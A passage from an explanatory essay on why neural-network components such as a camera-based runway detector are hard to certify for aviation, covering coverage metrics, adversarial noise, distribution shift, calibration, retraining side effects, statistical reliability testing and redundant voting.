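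Errors in the data have much the same effect as errors in requirements. The team found that the runway coordinates in a public database were typically wrong by a few metres, which is enough to make a label unusable. To correct the coordinates, the team marked the painted stripes by hand in 500 images, trained another network to find the stripes, and calculated the runway corners from that network's output. The data that serves as the requirements for one learned component therefore came partly from another learned component.

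Data may also not match the written conditions. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, checked the training images of the original LARD dataset against limits on the aircraft's position and angle. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images (about 64%) were within the limits.

That mistake was easy to find because each image came with a record of the aircraft's position. It is much harder to notice that a dataset has too few runways with worn paint, because nothing in writing mentions worn paint. An engineer who reads a requirement about reverse thrust can ask what happens on a wet runway, but no one can review 110,000 images that way. AVSI concluded that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification, because nothing guarantees that it is complete or even representative.

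Training can also repeat the Warsaw mistake of substituting a usual sign of something for the thing itself. If nearly every runway in the training images has a row of lights leading up to it, the network may come to rely on the lights, and unlike the substitution in Warsaw, this one would not be written down. The network would do well on similar test images and fail at an airport without the lights.

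### Tracing requirements to weights

Developers can carry out the two-way tracing that DO-178C requires on the program that performs a network's multiplications and additions, but that program would be the same if the network recognised cats instead of runways. The network's ability to find runways comes from its weights, and a detector typically has millions of them.

During training, each batch of images slightly changes a large share of the weights, and each weight affects the output for many different images, so no weight corresponds to a particular requirement. AVSI notes that engineers can extract all the weights and connections, but this information "does not describe the intended behavior". Engineers may therefore be unable to trace the network back to its requirements.

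The backward trace matters most for finding functions nobody asked for, like the maintenance shortcut in the reverse-thrust code. A network might have an unwanted function too, such as treating a straight canal as a runway, but engineers couldn't remove it by deleting a line because it would be spread over many weights that also help find real runways.

The way developers work also makes record-keeping harder. They train a network, look at its mistakes, change the data or the settings, and train it again. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a mismatch between this cycle and aviation standards that expect teams to complete and document one phase before they start the next. Teams can record which data and settings produced each network, but the records don't show what any part of the network does.

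AVSI went further in 2020 and called large networks incomprehensible to humans, but that claim is now too strong. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, can often work out what a neuron or a group of neurons responds to. They can test an explanation by switching those neurons off and seeing how the output changes. In the camera system, they might find neurons that respond to the painted stripes, or discover that the network relies on the approach lights, and either finding would be useful evidence for a certifier.

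Reviewers can't fully trace what a large network does, because nobody can yet give a complete account of what it computes. A reviewer who understands 90% of a network can't rule out an unwanted function in the rest. As *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) points out, engineers cannot enforce the meaning of an individual neuron and can only infer it after training. If they retrain the network, they have to check whether the neuron still means the same thing.

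### Full coverage of a two-neuron network

A very small network shows why structural coverage reveals so little about a learned component. Suppose the network's input is x, the aircraft's offset in metres from the runway centreline, positive to the right and negative to the left. The network should output the aircraft's distance from the centreline, |x|.

The network has two ReLU neurons, a common type that outputs its total if the total is positive and zero otherwise. After training, the totals are 3x − 20 for the first neuron and −x for the second. The network's output is the sum of the two neurons' outputs.

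| Offset x | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| −10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 20 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 20 |

The first two rows are the tests, and the network passes both. Together, the tests run every statement and make each neuron both active and inactive, so every decision has been both true and false. Each decision has only one condition (whether the total is positive), so the tests also achieve MC/DC, the measure that Level A requires. Yet when the aircraft is 5 metres to the right, the network places it on the centreline, and when it is 20 metres to the right, the network estimates twice that distance.

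A stricter tester might require tests of every combination of active and inactive neurons. These would expose the error at 5 metres, where both neurons are inactive, but might still miss the one at 20 metres, where the neurons are in the same state as in the first test. Testing every combination would also be impractical for larger networks. AVSI discusses a collision-avoidance network with only 300 hidden neurons (those between the inputs and the outputs), which could have up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations. Some networks use a smooth curve called tanh instead of ReLU. Their neurons have no branches, so a single test achieves full coverage. *Quantitative Projection Coverage* therefore describes full MC/DC as trivial for tanh networks and intractable for ReLU networks.

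Test coverage works better on conventional code because programmers write a branch when they need to treat some case differently, so a test that takes the branch tests a case that somebody thought was important. In a neural network, training determines when each neuron becomes active, and this needn't correspond to any case a person would recognise.

Researchers have proposed coverage measures specifically for neural networks. The simplest is neuron coverage, which *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines as having, for each hidden neuron, at least one test that activates it. The two tests above achieve it. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adapts MC/DC by treating each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as the conditions. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) considers measures of this kind more likely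 than others to be used in certification.

The evidence for neural network coverage measures is poor. If a coverage measure reflects test quality, test sets with more error-causing inputs should score higher. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reports a small experiment that tested this with an image classifier and 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. The correlation between an MC/DC-style measure and the share of images altered to cause mistakes was −0.54, so test sets with more of these images tended to score lower.

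*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of coverage measures on language models. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise, which suggests that coverage mostly rose because the inputs were new. The measures were better at tracking how diverse the test inputs were, which they did in 26 of 33 configurations. They may help a tester notice that the test inputs are all alike, but they give little reason to think that the tests have found the network's mistakes.

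### Small changes in the input

The camera system might find the runway in one image and miss it in another that looks the same to a person. Conventional software can also react sharply to a small change, for example when an airspeed passes a limit and triggers a warning. But a programmer wrote that limit, so testers know where it is and can test just above and below it. In a network, training sets the boundaries between one answer and another, and nobody has a list of them.

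Changes too small to see can reverse a network's answer about an image, partly because the network has so many inputs. Suppose an invisible change to one colour value shifts the total in some neuron by a millionth. If all three million values change so that their effects add up, the total shifts by 3, which may be enough to reverse the answer. Random changes mostly cancel out, but a network has many neurons, and some changes will matter.

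Dario and colleagues measured how changes to images affect a runway detector's accuracy. They trained a small detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway or drew a box whose overlap with the correct box was less than 70% of the area the two boxes covered together. The detector got 20% of the original images wrong. When the team added random noise, which left the runway in the same place, it got 32% wrong at the mildest of three levels, 60% at the middle level and 82% at the strongest.

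These rates are far too high for a landing system, but they come from a research model that the team scored by a strict rule and had not trained on noisy images. A commercial developer would presumably do much better. The comparison between noise levels is more useful, because it shows how quickly good performance on clean images can disappear.

An attacker can also choose the change. Dario and colleagues describe such adversarial inputs as designed to mislead a network while remaining imperceptible to people. They undermine an assumption behind many safety arguments, that dangerous inputs will be rare because they seldom occur naturally. That rarity no longer matters if someone can find such an input and put it in front of the camera. Human review also becomes less reliable, since a reviewer may see no difference between an image the network handles correctly and one it doesn't.

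### When conditions differ from the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The change may be only in appearance, such as different light or a scratched camera lens, or it may be in content, such as construction vehicles on a runway when every runway in the training images was clear. According to Cima and colleagues, developers can't guarantee performance on new data unless the inputs fit the distribution they identified during development.

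Bougacha and colleagues tested how the appearance of images affects detectors. They used the same list of aircraft positions in all five image programs, so the images differed mainly in how each program drew the scene. They trained eleven detectors: five on images from one program each, five on images from all but one program, and one on images from all five. The detector trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on new X-Plane images and poorly on images from every other program. The detector trained on all five programs performed best on average.

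Variety in the training data helps, but all of these images were synthetic, and a detector on an aircraft would have to work on real ones. The original LARD dataset includes real footage, but Dario and colleagues left it out of their test because their detector had learned only from synthetic images and would have needed further adaptation.

Other changes affected the detector unevenly. At the strongest level, it got 29% of images wrong with added fog, 41% with a frosted-glass blur, 61% with extra brightness and 62% with the picture out of focus. These results suggest that developers should measure each condition instead of guessing which ones will be hard. They don't prove that fog is the least dangerous, because the strengths aren't comparable from one kind of change to another.

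Shift also doesn't explain all the errors. Dario and colleagues checked which of the original test images were within the limits on the aircraft's position and had ordinary brightness, colour and detail. About 65% passed both checks. Based on the published figures, the detector got about 20% of those wrong, almost exactly the rate for the whole set. Most of its mistakes were therefore on images that were normal by these measures.

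### Wrong answers with high confidence

A detector usually gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score would be very useful if it showed when to ignore the detector. Missing a runway is bad, but the pilots can abandon the approach if the system reports that it can't find one. A confident report of a runway in the wrong place might lead the aircraft there.

Scores are trustworthy only if they are well calibrated, meaning that boxes with a score of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. Dario and colleagues accepted only boxes that scored at least 0.695, and 13% of those were wrong. This shows that a threshold can look cautious and still let many errors through. It doesn't prove bad calibration, because even with perfect calibration, three in ten boxes with a score of 0.7 would be wrong.

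A network's calibration also depends on the data. Developers can adjust the scores to match the error rate on a set of test images, but nothing guarantees that the match will hold in different conditions. In the two-neuron network, for example, the first neuron's output keeps growing as the aircraft moves right, even beyond the tested offsets. Many detectors convert a total of this kind into a score, with larger totals giving scores closer to 1. An image unlike anything in the training data can produce a very large total, and the detector then reports near-certainty.

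For this reason, researchers measure confidence separately from accuracy. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) evaluates networks that find runway corners, measuring their accuracy, their calibration and their ability to detect their own incorrect outputs. The most accurate network had a mean error of half a pixel on images already cropped around the runway. But a small average error can hide a few large errors, for which a reliable warning matters most.

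Conventional equipment can also give wrong output without warning, as the air data unit on Qantas flight 72 did. But engineers could at least study how that unit can fail and design a filter for those failures.

### Side effects of retraining

When engineers find a mistake in conventional software, they can usually change a few lines and use the trace to work out what else the change affects. This sometimes fails, as it may have with the A320 software update L104. To correct a mistake in a neural network, engineers usually add examples of it to the training data and train again, which can change any of the weights.

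The two-neuron network put the aircraft on the centreline when it was 5 metres to the right. Changing the first neuron's bias from −20 to −10 fixes that error, because 3 × 5 − 10 = 5. But it also changes the output for an offset of 10 metres from the correct 10 to 20. Training on both offsets at once would make the first neuron's total x, which is right everywhere. In a large network, nobody knows which examples the training would need to include to protect everything that already works.

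Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found a side effect of this kind when they retrained small language models to make fewer near-tied choices. The retraining cut the share of answers that changed when the model ran in a batch from 53.8% to 38.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. The harder they pushed for clear choices, the more accuracy fell.

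The closest evidence for runways is weaker. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector only on runways inside the stated conditions and another on those runways plus some slightly outside the conditions. The second detector found 7,808 of the 8,178 runways just outside the conditions, compared with 4,632 for the first. It scored lower on runways inside the conditions, at 0.627 against 0.697, but that score counted every detection of an outside runway as a false alarm. When the team gave credit for those detections, the second detector scored slightly higher than the first. The extra training changed what the detector reported, but may not have made it worse at finding the original runways.

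After retraining, developers therefore need to repeat all their earlier tests, not only those related to the mistake. Even then, they won't know whether the network now makes mistakes on untested images that it used to get right.

### How much of this is new?

Conventional software arguably has most of these problems too. Its requirements are often incomplete, as the Warsaw and 737 MAX accidents showed, and it meets inputs that nobody foresaw, such as the badly timed spikes on Qantas flight 72. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that software failures are systematic, so only a change to the design or something similar can remove the cause, and that large programs can seem to behave non-deterministically. A network's errors are also systematic, so if it misses the runway in a certain image, it will miss it every time it is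 given that image.

Engineers can specify the wrong requirements for either conventional software or a neural network, and checking the system against those requirements won't reveal the error. The two differ in how engineers can find and fix a mistake. After the Warsaw accident, anyone with access to the code could read the condition that blocked reverse thrust and work out which other landings it would affect. If a network failed to detect a runway in an image, investigators would have the image and all the network's weights. They could look for similar images that the network also gets wrong, and interpretability tools might suggest a cause, but they would have no written rule to correct.

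The size of the gap also depends on what the component does. AVSI describes using machine learning to tune the feedback settings of a flight controller, then putting the resulting numbers into conventional software. Those numbers come from training too, but engineers know what each one is for and can check the controller in the usual ways. A collision-avoidance network with five inputs, such as distances and speeds, is harder to understand, though each input still has a clear meaning and range. The camera system has three million inputs, and a single input gives almost no information about whether there is a runway ahead.

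## Can testing show that a learned component is reliable enough?

Nobody can read a large network's rules from its weights, so engineers might instead run the network for a long time and count its failures. This works for less severe failure conditions. Catastrophic ones have a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and showing that a network meets it would take far more testing than anyone can do. Testing alone can't show this for conventional software either, but its developers have other evidence to add.

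### How many hours without a failure?

If a component fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). A test is weak evidence if a bad component would often pass it, so testers make T long enough for this chance to be small. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, or about 3. A run of 3/λ hours without a failure therefore supports the claim that the true rate is below λ, with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the run has to last 4.6/λ hours. If the component fails once during the test, 95% confidence requires about 4.7/λ hours instead of 3/λ.

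The 95% means that a component with a failure rate of λ or worse would pass the test at most one time in twenty. People often misread it as a 95% chance that a component that passed is good, but that chance also depends on how likely the component was to be good before the test.

| Grade | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time needed with 100 copies running nonstop |
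|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 4 months |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 34 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

The last of these tests would take the world's commercial jets about 38 years to complete, because it requires 3 billion hours of flying. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports 78.3 million flight hours in 2025, excluding turboprops. The total Boeing has counted since 1959 is 1.97 billion hours, about two thirds of what the test requires.

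The best-known version of this argument is a 1993 paper by two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. It considers a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than 10⁻⁹. This is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour, and it implies an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures, or more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. To have only a small chance of passing a system ten times worse than required, they would need to wait for three failures, which would take 342 years.

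These calculations also assume that the test resembles real use and that testers notice every failure. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, shows how strict the first assumption is. Some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. A supplier's operating records will usually contain no such case. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail, even though the customer's inputs otherwise match the records. Ladkin also describes a developer who had deliberately avoided any dependence on GPS and assured the assessors that there was none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

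With a learned component, it is even harder to know which differences between the test and real use matter. A network may depend on the approach lights or on how one camera renders grey without its developers knowing.

Failures can also be hard to notice. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a monitor that can override a self-driving car. If the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, the braking may still have been unnecessary, so someone has to reconstruct what the car would otherwise have done. They also find that an assessor who is trying to be cautious can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions when a log records how many times the monitor was wrong but not whether it braked needlessly or failed to brake.

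### Why fixing bugs doesn't shorten the wait

Testers usually fix the faults they find, so the program should be more reliable at the end of testing than at the start. A reliability growth model uses the times between past failures to estimate how reliable the latest version is. If the trend in these times were dependable, developers could project it forward and skip most of the testing.

Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. According to the line they fitted, each bug removed cuts the probability by a factor of about four, so the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The 23rd would cause a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it at ten inputs a second would take about 340,000 years. Even the program that would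 reach the target soonest would need 45,000 years. These estimates assume that the trend continues until the failure probability is eleven orders of magnitude below anything in the data.

Real projects show the same slowdown. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) analyses test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. The remaining bugs are harder to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

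A fix can also introduce a new fault. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to become confident that it hasn't is to run the new version for a long time. Fixing a learned component usually means retraining it, so strictly speaking, the count of failure-free hours goes back to zero.

Discarding all the old evidence seems wasteful, so statisticians have looked for ways to give it some weight. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers an autonomous vehicle that moves to somewhat easier driving conditions. In its example, an assessor starts out 80% confident that the vehicle is very reliable. After 200 driving scenarios without failure in the new conditions, the assessor can be 84% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises this to 90%. Further evidence from the old conditions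 adds almost nothing, because the assessor's initial beliefs limit how high the confidence can go. Retraining could be handled similarly, but the assessor would need a reason to believe that the new network is no worse than the old one, and it isn't obvious what that reason would be for a large network.

### What careful development can show

Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that adding good engineering to testing helps, but that the combination often still falls short of 10⁻⁹ by several orders of magnitude.

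For an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running for the same time again. A thousand hours without failure therefore give an even chance of another thousand, and very little confidence about a million. A development method's past success doesn't add much either. If a method has succeeded in all of n projects, the same observer should put the chance that it succeeds in the next one at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes out of ten. This also assumes that the projects are alike and that someone knows the earlier programs were good enough, which for a limit of 10⁻⁹ would take an enormous number of operating hours.

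The limit on the reliability anyone can claim for software depends on the system, on what evidence engineers can collect about it, and on how much experience they have with similar systems. A nuclear shutdown program can in principle be a few lines long, so its assessors can hope to show much higher reliability than the assessors of an air traffic control network. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that they never proposed a universal limit and that one would be absurd, although many readers took their earlier paper to set one, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands.

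Their review also explains that developers who review requirements, trace code and test thoroughly are trying to leave no dangerous fault in the program. If they do this well, an observer can conclude, with some level of confidence, that the program is probably free of dangerous faults. But the observer can't infer from this how often the program would fail if a fault did remain. A standard that turns good practice into a failure rate confuses confidence that there are no dangerous faults with an estimate of how often the program fails.

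Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respect reject probabilities for software, because asking for them tempts companies to fool themselves. Others cite the impossibility of measuring a failure probability as low as 10⁻⁹ as proof that aviation was right not to ask for a measurement. Littlewood and Strigini reply that anyone who prefers one set of practices to another must believe that it makes accidents less likely, which is a claim about probability. This seems right, but it doesn't give a certifier a way to get the numbers.

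### A small Bayesian example

Confidence that a program is free of dangerous faults can reduce the testing needed, and Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows by how much. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a program has no fault that could cause a catastrophe. The assessor also has to assume something about how often the program would fail if it did have one. The cautious choice is a rate only just above the limit, because testing would take longest to reveal it. After T hours without a failure, the probability that the program is free of dangerous faults is

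0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−λT)), with λ = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

This reaches 95% after about 750 million hours, a quarter of the 3 billion that the simple rule requires. The next table gives the result for other starting points.

| Initial confidence that the program has no dangerous fault | Failure-free hours to reach 95% | Years of flying by the world's jets |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1 billion | 66 |
| 50% | 2.9 billion | 38 |
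| 80% | 1.6 billion | 20 |
| 90% | 750 million | 10 |
| 94% | 190 million | 2.5 |
| 95% | None | None |

Most of an assessor's final confidence that a component is reliable enough comes from the confidence they had before testing. An assessor who starts out 90% confident would need ten years of flying by every jet in the world to reach 95%.

The example simplifies a method that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support, and the method then uses the least favourable assumptions consistent with them. This caution is justified because an unsupported assumption can greatly reduce the amount of testing that seems necessary. If the assessor in the example had assumed that a faulty program fails once in a million hours, 750,000 clean hours would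 have been enough, a thousandth of the earlier figure, though nothing in the test data would have justified the change. Zhao and colleagues warn that assessors using ordinary Bayesian calculations can make such assumptions without deciding to, simply by using a convenient formula.

A starting point anywhere near 90% is hard to justify for a learned component. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks turned out, after long use, to have no dangerous fault. Companies that build flight software have decades of such experience, even if they publish little of it. There is hardly any such experience with neural networks in critical aircraft functions.

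It is also less plausible that a network has no dangerous fault, because a camera network should be expected to get some images wrong, whereas a program that follows a short list of requirements can be entirely correct. An assessor could instead start from the belief that the network's failure rate is acceptably low but not zero. But careful development supports that belief much less directly, and testing can't establish a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹. The most promising source of prior confidence that Zhao and colleagues offer is a separate, relatively simple safety system that may not use machine learning.

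### From images to hours

Developers usually measure a vision network's accuracy per image, but regulators set failure limits per flight hour. At ten images a second, a camera system processes 36,000 images an hour. If every wrong image caused a catastrophic failure, the limit of 10⁻⁹ such failures per hour would allow an error rate of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image. A network that is right 99.9% of the time, which would be very good for a runway detector, gets 36 images wrong every hour. Under that assumption, this is 36 billion times the limit.

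Sceptics about AI in aviation can easily read too much into such figures, because one wrong image need not cause a failure. A runway doesn't disappear for a tenth of a second, so the system can ignore an isolated miss. The effect of the errors depends on their timing. Simple filtering will remove all 36 wrong images if they are scattered through the hour, but if they come in a row, the system is wrong for 3.6 seconds, in which an airliner on approach covers about 250 metres.

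*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) converts a safety requirement into a performance requirement for the learned model in an aircraft emergency braking system. The system uses a camera to detect No Entry signs while the aircraft taxis, and warns the crew if they are approaching one. Missing a sign is a minor failure condition because the pilots are also looking for signs. Under the safety analysis, the system may miss a sign in no more than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations.

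The system collects 12 images as the aircraft approaches and confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six of them. To miss the sign, the network therefore has to be wrong in seven or more. Suppose it misses the sign in 10% of images and that the errors are independent. The binomial formula then gives

P(7 or more misses in 12) = Σ C(12, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹²⁻ᵏ, for k = 7 to 12,

which is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. A network with only 90% accuracy per image would be good enough. With the same voting rule and a miss rate of 2% per image, the result would be just under 10⁻⁹ per sign. Independence would let an ordinary research network reach the most famous number in aviation safety.

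The errors are not independent, as Pai makes clear. The 12 images show the same sign in the same light, so a network that fails on one is likely to fail on the next. Suppose 1% of signs are so faded that the network misses them in every image, and it misses the others in about 9% of images. Its average is still 10%, so it meets the per-image requirement. But the system misses at least 1% of signs, which is fifty times the limit.

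Pai therefore assumes independence to set a target for the network, but says that engineers can't rely on that assumption when they check the finished system. They have to test with realistic sequences of images and count missed signs. By the 3/λ rule, 15,000 approaches without a miss would support the limit of 2 in 10,000. That is practical, provided that the approaches cover enough different signs, airports and kinds of weather. Testing can meet most of the safety analysis's requirements for this system because the pilots would usually see the sign anyway, so the limit is lenient.

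### Guarantees from a test set

Statistical theory offers another way to make use of test images. A network's generalisation error is its error rate on new inputs from the conditions it was built for. Nobody can measure this exactly, but a generalisation bound limits how far it is likely to be from the error rate on a sample. A common one, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of independent test images needed:

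n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is the largest acceptable gap between the two rates and δ is the chance of exceeding it. For the sign detector, Pai chooses a gap of 1.2 percentage points and a chance of 1 in 1,000, which requires 26,393 images. The formula needs no knowledge of how the network works, so a certifier could apply it to a network that nobody understands.

But the number of images grows with the square of the precision. For a gap of 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence, the formula requires about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ images. At a million images a second, the test would take 84,000 years. For very rare failures, the 3/λ rule requires far fewer images, 3 billion for a rate of 10⁻⁹ per image, because it assumes that no failures occur during the test.

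Levy and Perl nevertheless propose to certify networks to 10⁻⁹ by statistical sampling, using a car braking system as their example. They use an existing tool, RoMA, which makes many slightly altered copies of an image. For each copy, it records the highest score the network gives to any wrong answer. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), adjusting the scale if necessary. If they do, it uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would score high enough to cause an error. Another tool averages the results over many images and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

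The curve lets the tool estimate probabilities far smaller than it could observe. A probability of 10⁻⁹ is six standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution, and a sample of a few thousand will almost never contain a point beyond four. The curve may therefore fit the data very well and still be wrong by a factor of a million about the tiny probability being estimated. Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact values on small collision-avoidance networks. This is encouraging for ordinary error rates, but an error of 1% is ten million times larger than the probability they want to certify. They acknowledge that some data doesn't fit a normal distribution even after adjustment, and that the guarantee then fails. Their example also compares an error probability per altered image with a limit per hour of operation, and at ten images a second the two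 differ by a factor of 36,000.

All of these formulas require independent samples, and image datasets contain fewer independent samples than images. The 110,000 runway images in LARD 2.0, for example, come from only 260 airports. For estimating whether a detector will work at a new airport, the sample size is closer to 260. Even if the detector worked perfectly at 260 airports that were not in its training data, the 3/λ rule would only support the claim that it fails at fewer than about 1.2% of airports.

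Reusing a test set can also make its results less reliable. If developers try twenty networks on the same images and keep the best, its score will be partly luck. Cima and colleagues advise evaluating a single finished network on the test data. They say that developers who evaluate several must control the process carefully, or the guarantee may no longer be valid. The guarantee also applies only to the conditions in the test images, so if none of them show rain, it doesn't apply in rain.

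Generalisation bounds are still useful. A developer who can show that the true error rate is below 12% knows more than a raw test score can establish, and the sign detector needs roughly that precision. The bounds are hopelessly inadequate only when used alone to show that a component meets the limits for catastrophic failures.

### Simulated hours

When real-world testing would take too long, testers can use simulation. By 2020, Waymo's self-driving cars had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads. That year, Zhao and colleagues put the company's simulated total at more than 10 billion miles.

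Butler and Finelli doubted in 1993 that faster testing would help much. A flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second and tends to use most of its computer's capacity, so there was little room to speed it up. Testers must also work out whether each answer is correct, which may take longer than producing it. The first objection is now much weaker. If 10,000 modern computers each ran a simple controller at 100 times its normal speed, they would complete 3 billion hours in about four months. Rendering realistic camera images is much slower, but for some systems computing time is no longer a decisive obstacle.

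Littlewood and Strigini (2011) made a similar point about faster computers, and observed that other doubts then become more important. Testers have to trust both the program that generates the inputs and the oracle, which is the program that decides whether each output is correct. For a camera system, the oracle is easier to build in simulation than in real life, because the simulator sets the runway's exact position. The inputs are harder to trust. For the runway detector trained only on X-Plane images, three billion hours without a failure in that simulator would have been almost no evidence of how it performs on images from other programs, let alone from a real camera with a dirty lens.

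More simulated hours can't remove the doubt about what the simulator leaves out. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that it omits some condition in which the component would fail too often. If the component passes every simulated test, the chance is still 10%, because it would have passed those tests whether or not such a condition exists. The assessor's confidence that the component is reliable enough therefore can't rise above 90%, however many simulated tests it passes.

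Testers can reduce doubt about the simulator by flying real approaches, recreating them in simulation and checking that the component behaves the same way in both. If it does, they have good reason to trust the simulator in ordinary conditions. But the failures that decide whether a component meets the 10⁻⁹ requirement are likely to happen in rare conditions, for which there may be no real flight to compare.

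Simulation is more useful when testers know which rare conditions to look for. Importance sampling, one of the methods that Salako and Muhammad list, generates dangerous situations far more often than they occur in practice and then corrects for the difference. Suppose a low sun shines into the camera during a landing on a wet runway once in every 100,000 flight hours. Failures from this cause will stay below 10⁻⁹ per hour if the system fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 such landings. By the 3/λ rule, 30,000 simulated landings without a failure would be enough to show this, instead of 3 billion hours of mostly uneventful flight.

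The calculation depends on the simulated glare being realistic and on the figure of 100,000 hours being about right. It also covers only that one hazard. To support a claim about the whole system, the testers would need to know every condition that could make it fail and how often each one occurs. Conventional software has the same problem. Anyone who had thought to simulate the badly timed spikes on Qantas flight 72 could probably have found the flaw quickly, but A330s flew for years before the upset.

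## Does redundancy work for learned components?

Testing can't show that a single network meets the limit for catastrophic failures, but it could show that a network fails in fewer than 1 in 20,000 landings. With redundancy, two or three such networks would have to fail together before anyone was in danger. If their failures were independent, the probabilities would multiply, and engineers would only need to test each network to a failure rate that testing can confirm. This reasoning is sound for parts that break at random, but it is far too optimistic for conventional software, and measurements so far suggest that the same is true of neural networks.

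### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three flight computers calculate the same command, and a voter passes on any answer that at least two of them give. The system fails if two or more computers fail on the same flight. If each fails with probability p and the failures are independent, each of the three possible pairs fails with probability p². Adding the pairs counts a failure of all three computers three times, so the exact probability is

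3p² − 2p³.

With p = 10⁻⁴, this is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, so three computers that each fail once in 10,000 flights together fail about once in 33 million. Butler and Finelli consider independence a reasonable assumption for physical faults if the computers have separate boxes and power supplies, electrical isolation and enough shielding.

Suppose that 1% of each computer's failures have a shared cause, such as a loss of cooling, that stops all three at once. The probability of this common-mode failure is 1% of 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁶, which is more than 30 times the probability of all the combinations of independent failures together.

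| Design | Independent failures | Shared cause (1% of failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Three computers, p = 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Five computers, p = 10⁻⁴, three must agree | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Three computers, p = 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁷ |

Adding two computers makes independent failures 3,000 times rarer but leaves the shared cause as likely as before. To make the shared cause as rare as independent failures were in the first design, engineers would have to cut its share of failures from 1% to 0.03%.

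### Identical copies of a program

Identical copies of a program share every design fault. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) collects several cases of copies failing together. The Ariane 5 rocket had two navigation units with identical hardware and software. In 1996 the backup unit shut down because a number was too large for the program to store. The active unit shut down a moment later for the same reason, and the rocket was lost.

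On 14 June 2020, all three primary flight-control computers on a China Airlines Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it touched down in Taipei. The crew lost the ground spoilers, the thrust reversers and the automatic brakes, and stopped the aircraft with the brake pedals about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had been used on more than 8.7 million flights with no other known event of this kind.

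Moving the function into hardware wouldn't necessarily help. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a circuit complicated enough to do the program's job may be just as hard to get right.

### How Airbus and Boeing make the channels differ

Both large manufacturers use dissimilar redundancy, which means building the channels differently so that they are less likely to share a fault. Ashmore and colleagues describe the two designs.

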